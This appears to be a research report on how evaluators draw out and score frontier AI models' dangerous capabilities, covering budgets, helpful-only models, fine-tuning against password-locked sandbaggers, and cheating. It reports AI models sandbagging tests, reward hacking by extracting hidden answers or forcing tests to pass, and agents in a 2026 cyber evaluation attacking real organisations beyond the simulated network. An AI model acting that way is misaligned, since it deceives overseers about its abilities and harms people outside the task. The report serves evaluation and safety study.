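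In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. An evaluator who uses the same scaffold for every model may therefore underestimate some of them.

OpenAI recommends choosing the scaffold to suit the claim being tested. To compare models, evaluators should keep the scaffold and budget the same, or use a fixed set of scaffolds chosen in advance. To find out whether a model has a capability, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex. METR's comparison suggests that using Codex wouldn't have raised GPT-5's score, but the result may not carry over to models that OpenAI has trained more closely around Codex.

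### How much a larger budget adds

The best-known figure on budgets comes from AISI's cyber range tests. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or percentage points, but a relative increase seems more likely. On the 32-step simulation The Last Ones, 59 percentage points would be about 19 extra steps, and AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model it had tested, averaged only 16 steps in total. A relative increase of 59% would take a model from 10 steps to about 16, which is considerable progress but wouldn't complete the attack.

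There is also less evidence at large budgets. In AISI's April comparison, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had about ten runs each at up to 100 million tokens. Four other models had ten or fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, and two older models stopped at 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The other two had leveled off, with the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a low score and a newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one.

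The measured gain depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues started from the upper end of typical evaluation budgets, which they estimated at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Raising these to 10 million and 30 million added only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points. Both results can be right because most of the improvement came at smaller budgets.

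Some tasks gain almost nothing from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and the score rose by 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

A fixed token budget cuts off long tasks first. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks of its own, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed. The token count grew as human time to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend. On The Last Ones, an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

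The token budget affects estimates of time horizons as well as success rates. For one recent model, the 80% horizon on AISI's hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. To exclude lucky successes, they counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs.

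Small budgets matter too, especially for an attacker who can start over. Wei and colleagues calculated the gain from eight hours on one H100, a chip for running AI models, which would cost less than $36. They tested an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, on 36 tasks from a high-school hacking competition. The agent's success rate rose by more than 40%, from 58% to above 81%. Having the model revise its own instructions after each failure worked best, but repeated attempts and longer runs also helped considerably.

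Part of this gain comes from a change in how Wei and colleagues counted successes. The 58% is the success rate on one attempt, but for environments that the attacker can reset, they counted a success if any of several attempts worked. That is a fair measure for an attacker working on a private copy of a program, but it would overstate the danger to a login page that locks accounts after a few failures. For targets like that, they allowed one attempt, so the attacker had to improve the agent beforehand, for example by fine-tuning it, which usually takes more computing.

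### One long run or many short ones

A budget of 100 million tokens can pay for one run of that length or ten runs of 10 million. Let S(t) be the chance that a run succeeds within its first t tokens. With a total budget B, one long run succeeds with probability S(B). If the evaluator divides the budget among k independent runs, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − S(B/k))^k

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task in one run of 100 million tokens. Splitting those tokens into ten runs of 10 million is better if each short run has a 10% chance of success, because the chance of at least one success is then 65%. If each short run has only a 5% chance, that figure falls to 40%, and the single long run is better. On The Last Ones, ten runs of 10 million tokens would probably all have failed, since no model finished with fewer than 30 million.

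Several short runs do better than one long run when a run that hasn't succeeded early has probably gone wrong, but worse when the model needs time to build on what it has found.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a model whose success rate might rise from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If these were its chances on a single task, the formula gives 25 runs of 2 million tokens a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for the one long run, while using no more tokens. If the rates were averages over many tasks, the short runs might do much worse, because some tasks may be impossible to finish in 2 million tokens.

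McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches by reanalyzing their runs and averaging the results over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs sharing the budget | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 10 million | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 |
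| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |

The ten-run figures depend on a perfect verifier. Splitting the budget helped most on the two sets of questions that models answered without tools, and a real user would often have no verifier for those questions. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same obstacle across ten models, which couldn't reliably choose among their own answers. This limited the value of parallel runs, and longer runs eventually stopped helping.

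Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although the test included only twelve problems. A rule that always splits the budget into ten runs could therefore make a new model look weaker relative to an old one.

The best choice may lie between these extremes. Liu and colleagues studied open-ended problems on which a solution can keep improving, and rated solutions with the Elo system used in chess. Independent attempts provide a simple baseline, because a group with ten times as many attempts as another is ten times as likely to contain the best solution overall, which corresponds to a 400-point Elo advantage. A session that gains less than 400 points when its token budget grows tenfold is therefore using the extra tokens less well than fresh attempts would.

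The coding agents that Liu and colleagues tested often beat this rate early in a session and fell below it later. On a shape-packing problem, Kimi K2.7 fell below it after about 38 million tokens. With 100 million tokens in total, three sessions scored 264 points higher than one session and 355 higher than ten, which corresponds to finding the better solution about 82% and 89% of the time. The researchers say their rule predicted three sessions, but the rule as stated rounds 100/38 down to two. The result supports an intermediate number of sessions more clearly than it supports the exact rule.

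One proposed explanation is that an agent commits to an approach early and has trouble abandoning it, so extra tokens improve that approach. A new session might start with a better one.

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, AISI and the security company Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success at several run lengths. On difficult tasks, they found that this cost fell at first as runs got longer, because very short runs rarely succeeded, and later rose as more money went to runs that had already gone wrong. An attacker who can restart freely would get the most for their money at the run length with the lowest cost per success. An attacker with only one try would care more about the success rate of a long run, even if it costs more.

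### What a rising curve allows an evaluator to conclude

Evaluators can measure success at many budgets from one set of runs. They give the model a large token budget, record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, and calculate the share of runs that succeeded within each smaller budget. The resulting curve shows how much the model can do with few tokens, how much more it can do with many, and whether it was still improving when the test ended. Two models that both score 40% at 10 million tokens may have very different curves, with one flat since 1 million and the other still rising.

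If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do, so a low score can't rule out success at larger budgets. OpenAI recommends describing the result as performance under that scaffold and budget, not as the model's maximum capability.

AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. If the trend continued, a model that scored 20% at 10 million tokens and gained five points per doubling would reach 50% at 640 million. But the trend might level off before then, or a few hard tasks might become solvable all at once, so AISI is still working on ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets.

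An agent's results can still be improving as it nears its token limit even when a larger budget wouldn't help. METR noticed that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still gaining as it approached its limit of 8 million tokens, but when METR reran the test with 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR's scaffold shows the agent how many tokens it has left, so an agent may wait until near the limit to submit work that it could have submitted earlier. In its 2024 study, METR didn't tell the agents their limits, so it could more safely use the same runs to estimate results for smaller budgets.

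Evaluators also need a rule for deciding whether a curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues converted the gain over the last doubling of the budget to a rate per tenfold increase, and treated any rate below one percentage point as weak growth. This standard is strict because one point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points per doubling. With 500 runs, five on each of 100 tasks, two successes during the last doubling would be enough to classify the curve as still rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one would be enough.

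Even if results truly level off as the token budget grows, this shows only that more tokens don't help with that scaffold. The GPT-4 agents in METR's 2024 study had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, and AISI says that many models' results leveled off quickly until about November 2025. The cause may be the model, a full context window, or a stopping rule that ends runs too soon. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing both the number of attempts and the length of runs until results stop improving, and publishing evidence of the plateau. A developer that wants to rule out a capability would also need to try other scaffolds.

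A success rate that is still rising with budget is less of a problem if the test already covers more than the attacker could spend. An evaluator who tested up to $1,000 per run can read off the success rate for an attacker limited to $100. That conclusion may not last because, as AISI points out, falling token prices will make larger budgets affordable to more people.

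## Removing refusals and fine-tuning the model

A larger budget or more attempts can reveal an ability only if the model tries to use it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses every time scores zero whether it gets one attempt or a thousand, just as a model without the ability would.

Refusals hide less of a model's ability when the model refuses only some of the time than when it always refuses. Suppose a model agrees to attempt a task with probability r and succeeds with probability q when it tries. If it refuses at random, its success rate per attempt is rq. A model with q = 0.3 that agrees one time in twenty would succeed in 1.5% of attempts, and its chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 14% instead of 97%. Enough attempts would still reveal the ability, as long as r isn't zero.

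A model can also hide an ability by giving wrong answers that look like honest attempts. Evaluators can count refusals, but they cannot tell from the scores whether a model is hiding an ability or lacks it.

### Testing a model that doesn't refuse

To measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, evaluators test a helpful-only model, a version the developer has trained or adjusted to rarely refuse. Some developers have no earlier version without refusals, because they train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same stage. As Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, these developers have to make a helpful-only model separately. A helpful-only model should comply with every request it can help with, and do at least as well as the released version on subjects where neither refuses. If it does worse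 on those subjects, the extra training may have damaged it, which would make a low score on a dangerous task misleading.

Companies have not always met this standard. Meta described some models in its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues found that the models still refused requests. Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without specifying how often those versions refused.

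Refusals affect scores on some tests more than others. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to release, did on four biology tests. The model scored zero on one of them, a set of free-response questions about biological threats, because it refused to answer. After OpenAI researchers trained it further to stop refusing and to improve at biology, it beat the human expert baseline on the same questions. The model seldom refused on the other three tests, which used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

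Bowen and colleagues want developers to report results for both the helpful-only and released versions. The helpful-only result estimates what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, which is what capability thresholds concern. The released version's result shows how well the safeguards held against the attacks that testers tried, though other attacks may work better. A model that has a dangerous ability but consistently refuses harmful requests might be suitable for restricted access through the developer's servers, but not for a release of its weights.

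### Drawing out an ability or teaching one

Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's weights, usually with far less data than the original training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of a task. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that led to high scores. Retrying a task or changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so a success clearly shows what the tested model can do. When a model succeeds after fine-tuning, someone can object that the evaluators taught it the capability they were testing for.

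In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give two definitions that help with this objection. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it respond that way. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask for a translation in the style of a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. By these definitions, a model doesn't possess a capability that appears only after fine-tuning, although Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can fine-tune the model could still exploit that capability.

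Evaluators can't easily avoid the problem by choosing their training tasks carefully. If they train the model on the same kind of task as the test, it may simply learn the task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* says that even GPT-2, a very early model, could probably be trained to evade a safety test by responding to a trigger such as the date 2024. If evaluators instead use training tasks that are very different from the test, the model may perform honestly in training and sandbag only on the test.

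Making a model helpful-only may not be enough to stop it from underperforming on dangerous-capability tests. Training that includes some dangerous tasks should remove a general aversion to them, because the aversion shows up during training. But a model that underperforms on only a few strategically important tests may never do so during training, where it could be corrected.

Whether fine-tuning drew out an existing ability or taught a new one matters most when access to the model is restricted. Users who can't fine-tune the model can't obtain an ability it would first have to learn, but they might find by chance a prompt that brings out one it already has. A model that sandbags could also use an ability it already has without being asked.

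### Recovering an ability that researchers hid

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models to test how well fine-tuning could draw them out. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Using the password, the researchers could see how well each model was able to perform. They then tried to recover that performance by fine-tuning the models, without using the password.

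| Task | Problems in the dataset | Recovery after fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Nearly complete, with one demonstration often enough for most of it |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Nearly complete, with one demonstration often enough for most of it |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Large gains from few demonstrations, but well short of complete |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Nearly complete, but only after a few hundred demonstrations |

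One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so a large gain from a single example is strong evidence that the ability was already there. Needing many examples is much weaker evidence that the ability was missing. The locked models had the ability to answer the multiple-choice questions but still needed hundreds of examples, possibly because a one-letter answer contains little information.

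How an ability was hidden also affects how much data it takes to bring it out. In a toy task of applying simple functions to digits, Greenblatt and colleagues compared small models locked throughout training with ones locked afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to reach the same performance.

The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote them, the locked models ended up better than Llama but often far below their own full ability. The improvement over Llama probably came from the locked models' own ability, since Llama couldn't have demonstrated it. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that the shortfall weakens the conclusions one can draw from tests like Anthropic's, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to test it for weapons and cyber capabilities.

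Transfer to tasks outside the training examples is another kind of evidence that a model already had an ability. Locked models trained on 512 demonstrations from one part of a subject, such as a single difficulty level in mathematics, usually recovered as much performance across the whole subject as those trained on demonstrations from all of it. In a model locked on both code and mathematics, training on either one also recovered performance in the other. A model that programs better after training on mathematics could probably already program. But demonstrations from a subject that the researchers hadn't locked were not very effective, so a lack of transfer doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

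Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write a good demonstration but someone can recognize a good answer. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions per round for 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the model's hidden ability to write code and explain errors. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely produced correct solutions. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the same occasional successes that pass@k counts, and has none to reinforce if hundreds of attempts all fail.

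Human demonstrations have a different weakness. Training an agent to work like a person could make it worse, because it may do best with methods no person would use. Redwood Research notes that agents on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants.

A password lock is also a simple rule, and the researchers made no special effort to protect it against fine-tuning. A model that hid an ability strategically might do so in a way that depends on context, or might show too little of the ability for reinforcement learning to find it. The experiments show that fine-tuning can recover a hidden ability with little effort, but a developer can't assume it always will.

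### Telling a sandbagging model from an honest one

Another possible test is to give a weaker model the same training. Suppose eight demonstrations raise a suspect model's score from 20% to 60%, and a weaker model's from 20% to 25%. Both models saw the same demonstrations, so the suspect model's extra gain must come from a difference between the models. The suspect model could have had a hidden ability, or it could just learn faster because it is stronger.

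This ambiguity caused trouble in a contest between two teams of researchers from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Greenblatt and colleagues and *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) had used password-locked models to test whether elicitation could recover hidden abilities. The contest added honest models to see whether investigators could tell them apart from the locked ones.

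One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers based on Llama 3.3 70B, and each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, scoring within 5 points of the models they were made from. The team could also give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

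The investigators first had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging, partly because the odd habits looked suspicious. A probe correctly indicated deception in the other sandbagger, but double negatives also triggered the probes in models that weren't hiding anything.

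The investigators then had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to sixteen demonstrations written by Claude Opus 4.1. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes improved honest models too, and the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than the average from random guessing.

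A developer deciding whether a model has reached a threshold needs to know what the model can do, and doesn't need to prove that the model was sandbagging. The score after fine-tuning is the better guide to what the model can do, though it may overstate what users without fine-tuning access could obtain. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution because it removes sandbagging more reliably than anyone can detect it.

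However, the training has to be on the tested task. Taylor and colleagues also tried training the models not to refuse, and training them on demonstrations of tests on which they weren't sandbagging, but neither worked. A helpful-only model can therefore still sandbag, which fits Redwood Research's concern about underperformance confined to a few tests. Training on a dangerous task is also difficult in practice, because correct demonstrations may be hard to obtain, or evaluators may prefer not to produce them.

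The game had one team of investigators and only ten models, including those in a trial round. Its questions also had clear right answers, which many realistic attack simulations lack. The models had learned to underperform directly, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that did reason in writing might be easier to catch, or harder to correct if it adapted to resist the training.

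### The worst case for released weights

OpenAI used fine-tuning on a much larger scale before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues wanted to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the model after downloading it. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

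The researchers made a version of the model that almost never refused, then used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to answer questions with a web browser and to find errors deliberately introduced into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competition problems at high-school and college level and kept the professional-level problems for the final test, so memorized answers alone could not explain a gain on that test.

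OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, its own restricted-access model, and with three leading open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and below it on the rest. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Despite the targeted training, it remained worse than human experts at debugging protocols, and having several copies vote on the answer didn't help.

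The fine-tuned model also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models but wouldn't substantially advance them. OpenAI took this into account when deciding to release the weights.

OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little. However, the argument from o3 depends on OpenAI's earlier judgment of o3 being right, and comparing each release with the best model already available can make every release look like a small step while the total risk keeps growing.

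Wallace and colleagues also tested whether leaving biology out of the original training had limited the model's abilities. They gave the same training against refusals to o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much biological data. The two models then performed similarly in biology, as they did on general tests, so halving the data seems to have had little effect. Filtering may work better in specialized models. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering was effective in open models of proteins, but that fine-tuning might undo its effects.

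Developers need stronger assumptions for released weights because they can't withdraw the model later. With restricted access, a developer can keep its filters running, watch for misuse, and test the model again when someone invents a better scaffold or training method. Once the weights are public, anyone can apply such a method. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community" in a test, so the developer has to forecast improvements and allow for them. For an open release, that means assuming that the model won't refuse, that someone will fine-tune it on the dangerous task itself, and that they will have better tools than exist on the day of the test.

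It then matters little whether fine-tuning drew out an ability or taught it. If a million dollars of training gives the model the ability, an attacker with a million dollars can get it, so the important questions are how much the training costs and who could pay for it.

Some cases fall between open and restricted models. Bowen and colleagues note that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on its servers with no restriction on the training data, which made it easy to remove the model's safeguards. Someone could also steal a restricted model's weights. A developer that offers fine-tuning, or doubts its own security, should therefore test a restricted model more like an open one.

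### Hazards of testing without safeguards

Strong elicitation gives a capable model tools, a difficult goal and few restrictions, and in 2026 this led to harmful actions outside the tests. OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face, and agents that AISI was testing in July acted against real people and organizations. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed open internet access, both common practice when measuring a model's maximum capability. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulated network they were supposed to attack. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

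The agents were trying to complete the task, and some of AISI's choices made matters worse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the task without going outside its limits. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need the instruction.

An evaluator can't count on a model to recognize where the test ends. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation with Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model responsible for most of the actions. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

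AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations while they ran, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It resumed most of its evaluation work around the beginning of October.

OpenAI had also stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

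These precautions can lower a model's measured performance. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, and an agent that can't download a tool it needs may fail at a task it could otherwise do. AISI intends to keep its tests realistic under the new controls. Where it can't, a failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, as it is under a token cap.

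## Which runs to exclude or repeat before counting

A run can understate an agent's capability if a download is blocked, or overstate it if the agent copies the answer from a public website. Evaluators have to decide whether to exclude, rescore or repeat such runs before they calculate either a pre-retry or a post-retry result, and each choice can change that result.

In *HippoCamp*, a benchmark of 581 questions about the files on simulated personal computers, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) rerun a question if the output can't be read as an answer, the answer is empty, a tool fails to provide a file, or the run hits a hard time limit. The repeat uses the same question, environment and budget. They count a valid but wrong answer as a failure and don't rerun the question.

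Repeating wrong answers would turn a first-attempt score into an undisclosed retry score. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of attempts. If evaluators find an excuse to repeat half of its failures once and count the new results, its expected score rises to about 40%.

### Setting the rules before seeing the results

Yang and colleagues specified their policy in advance. Evaluators who decide after seeing the results know how each exclusion will change the score. Suppose three of ten runs succeed, but one success involved a questionable shortcut and one failure followed a tool error. Excluding only the failure gives 3 out of 9, or 33%, while excluding only the success gives 2 out of 9, or 22%. An evaluator could defend either exclusion on its own. A developer that hopes to stay below a threshold might, without intending to mislead, examine every success for cheating and never check the failures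 for broken tools.

For a test of dangerous capabilities, a reasonable set of rules might be:

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The connection, tools or scorer failed for a reason outside the model | Repeat the run from the beginning |
| The scorer couldn't read the model's answer | Have a person grade the same answer |
| The model gave a wrong or empty answer, or used up its budget | Count a failure |
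| The model refused | Report the refusal separately and test a helpful-only version |
| Nobody could solve the task as built | Repair or remove it for every model |
| The model got credit through a shortcut | Don't count a success; close the shortcut and repeat the task |
| The model found or remembered a leaked answer | Don't count a success; replace the task |

These rules allow fewer repeats than *HippoCamp* does, because time limits and empty answers can reflect the model's ability. Suppose a model answers correctly in 30% of runs, answers wrongly in 20% and runs out of time in the other 50% because it can't finish the work. Repeating the unfinished runs until each gives an answer would raise its score to 60%. Yang and colleagues had to rerun ChatGPT's agent mode, their best-performing system, so often that they warn of extra variation between runs. If many runs end at the limit, evaluators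 can raise the budget for every task instead of giving extra tries only to the runs that went badly.

Tool crashes also need a closer look when the agent's own commands may have caused them. An attacker's agent could crash its tools in the same way, so repeating those runs would hide a real weakness.

Broken tasks can cap a model's score. If 10 of 50 tasks are impossible, a model that solves every working task scores 80% and cannot reach an indicative threshold of 85%. OpenAI considers broken tasks common enough to treat as a standard risk, and lists wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions and unreliable services among the causes. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) removed 15 of its 170 software tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack.

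Evaluators need independent evidence that a task is broken before they remove it, such as a missing file or a specialist who can't complete it under the same conditions. A model's failure isn't enough, since removing tasks on that basis would remove the hard ones along with the broken ones. Evaluators won't foresee every problem, so they will sometimes have to add an exclusion rule after the test has started. They can apply it to all the runs, including those of any comparison models, and publish the score with and without it.

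### Shortcuts and leaked answers

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found more cheating than in any public model it had run with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

This definition needs care in a hacking test, where the model is supposed to exploit bugs. A model that breaks into the target through a flaw the evaluators didn't know about has still broken in, but one that alters the scoring program hasn't. Evaluators can check whether the same shortcut would exist against a real target. For example, a real attacker can look up a published flaw in common software, but won't find a published walkthrough of the particular company network they want to enter.

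*Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating on hacking tasks, cites an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues. On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, the audit found that 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) had relied on published solutions or overwritten tests. The share of all attempts would be lower. The study also describes an agent that researchers at UC Berkeley built to exploit weak tests. It scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, by making every test report a pass.

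Reviewers can see a web search in the record of a run, but they may see nothing unusual if the model learned the answer during training. OpenAI therefore recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking, before a run starts, whether the model can reproduce details of the task.

Published cheating rates can be much higher than the Cybench figure, but they often measure something else. *CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests whether agents take planned opportunities to cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. An ordinary test may offer fewer opportunities to cheat, or different ones. *CheatBench* also counts a software task as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt, so the rate for software tasks can rise just because an agent made more attempts.

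### How to score a run in which the model cheated

When a model succeeds by cheating, the success is false, but the model might have succeeded without cheating. Suppose ten runs include three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs in which the model cheated. Counting the four runs as failures gives a success rate of 30%, discarding them gives 50%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. If the model had worked honestly in all ten runs, it would have scored between 30% and 70%. Discarding the runs gives a fair estimate only if the model was as likely to cheat on runs it could have completed honestly as on runs it couldn't. If it mostly cheats when it is stuck, 50% is too high.

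METR usually counts cheating as failure, which lowered its estimated time horizon for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. METR published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol under all three methods.

| Treatment of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

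METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, so the result depends mainly on which runs METR detected as cheating and how it scored them. METR believes the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks also influence how often a model cheats, so different wording could have changed the estimate even if the model's ability stayed the same.

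METR's method of calculating a horizon makes the problem worse for a strong model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve of success against human completion time crosses 50%. When a model completes most of the shorter tasks, the longest ones largely determine that point. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more after its January revision, and discarding the cheating runs left several informative long tasks with no data. This helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR also regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out both of the higher estimates.

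METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Its own test couldn't settle the question, so METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

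Repeating the affected tasks after removing the shortcuts would provide better evidence than any of the three scoring methods. Until then, it is safer to use the low estimate when claiming that a model has a capability and the high estimate when claiming that it doesn't.

### False successes across many attempts

Suppose a model can't do a task at all, but 2% of its attempts produce a false success. The chance of at least one false success in k attempts is 1 − 0.98^k.

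| Attempts | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 100 | 87% |

If all 100 tasks in a test were like this, the model's average score would be about 2% with any number of attempts. But if evaluators gave it 40 attempts per task and counted any success as solving the task, it would appear to solve about 55 of them. Extra attempts make rare scoring errors more likely to show up, just as they do rare abilities.

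Repeated attempts produce fewer falsely solved tasks if the errors cluster in a few tasks. If two of the 100 tasks always produced a false success and the others never did, the first-attempt error would again be 2%, but 40 attempts would still produce only two falsely solved tasks. Evaluators can't tell from the average error rate whether the errors cluster.

Reviewers therefore need to check each success gained by retrying. In the first example, 4,000 attempts would produce about 80 recorded successes, few enough for people to read. To show that the model can solve a task, reviewers need to confirm only one genuine success, but to calculate a success rate they have to check every recorded success.

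Reviewing recorded successes matters most when genuine successes are rare, because most of the successes an imperfect verifier records may then be false. A single recorded success in a hundred attempts is weak evidence until someone has read the run.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes any scores. Some false successes will probably still get through. If review caught nine in ten of them, the 2% error rate would fall to 0.2%, but 40 attempts would still have about an 8% chance of producing at least one false success that reviewers missed. Tests that allow more attempts therefore need more accurate review.

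Reviewers should also read a sample of the failures. A faulty scorer may reject the same correct solution every time, in which case more attempts won't reveal the model's ability.

### When cheating shows a dangerous skill

In another of METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. Making a system disclose protected information is also part of hacking, so a run that METR's method counts as a programming failure may be evidence of a cyber capability, even though it doesn't show that the model could have written the software honestly.

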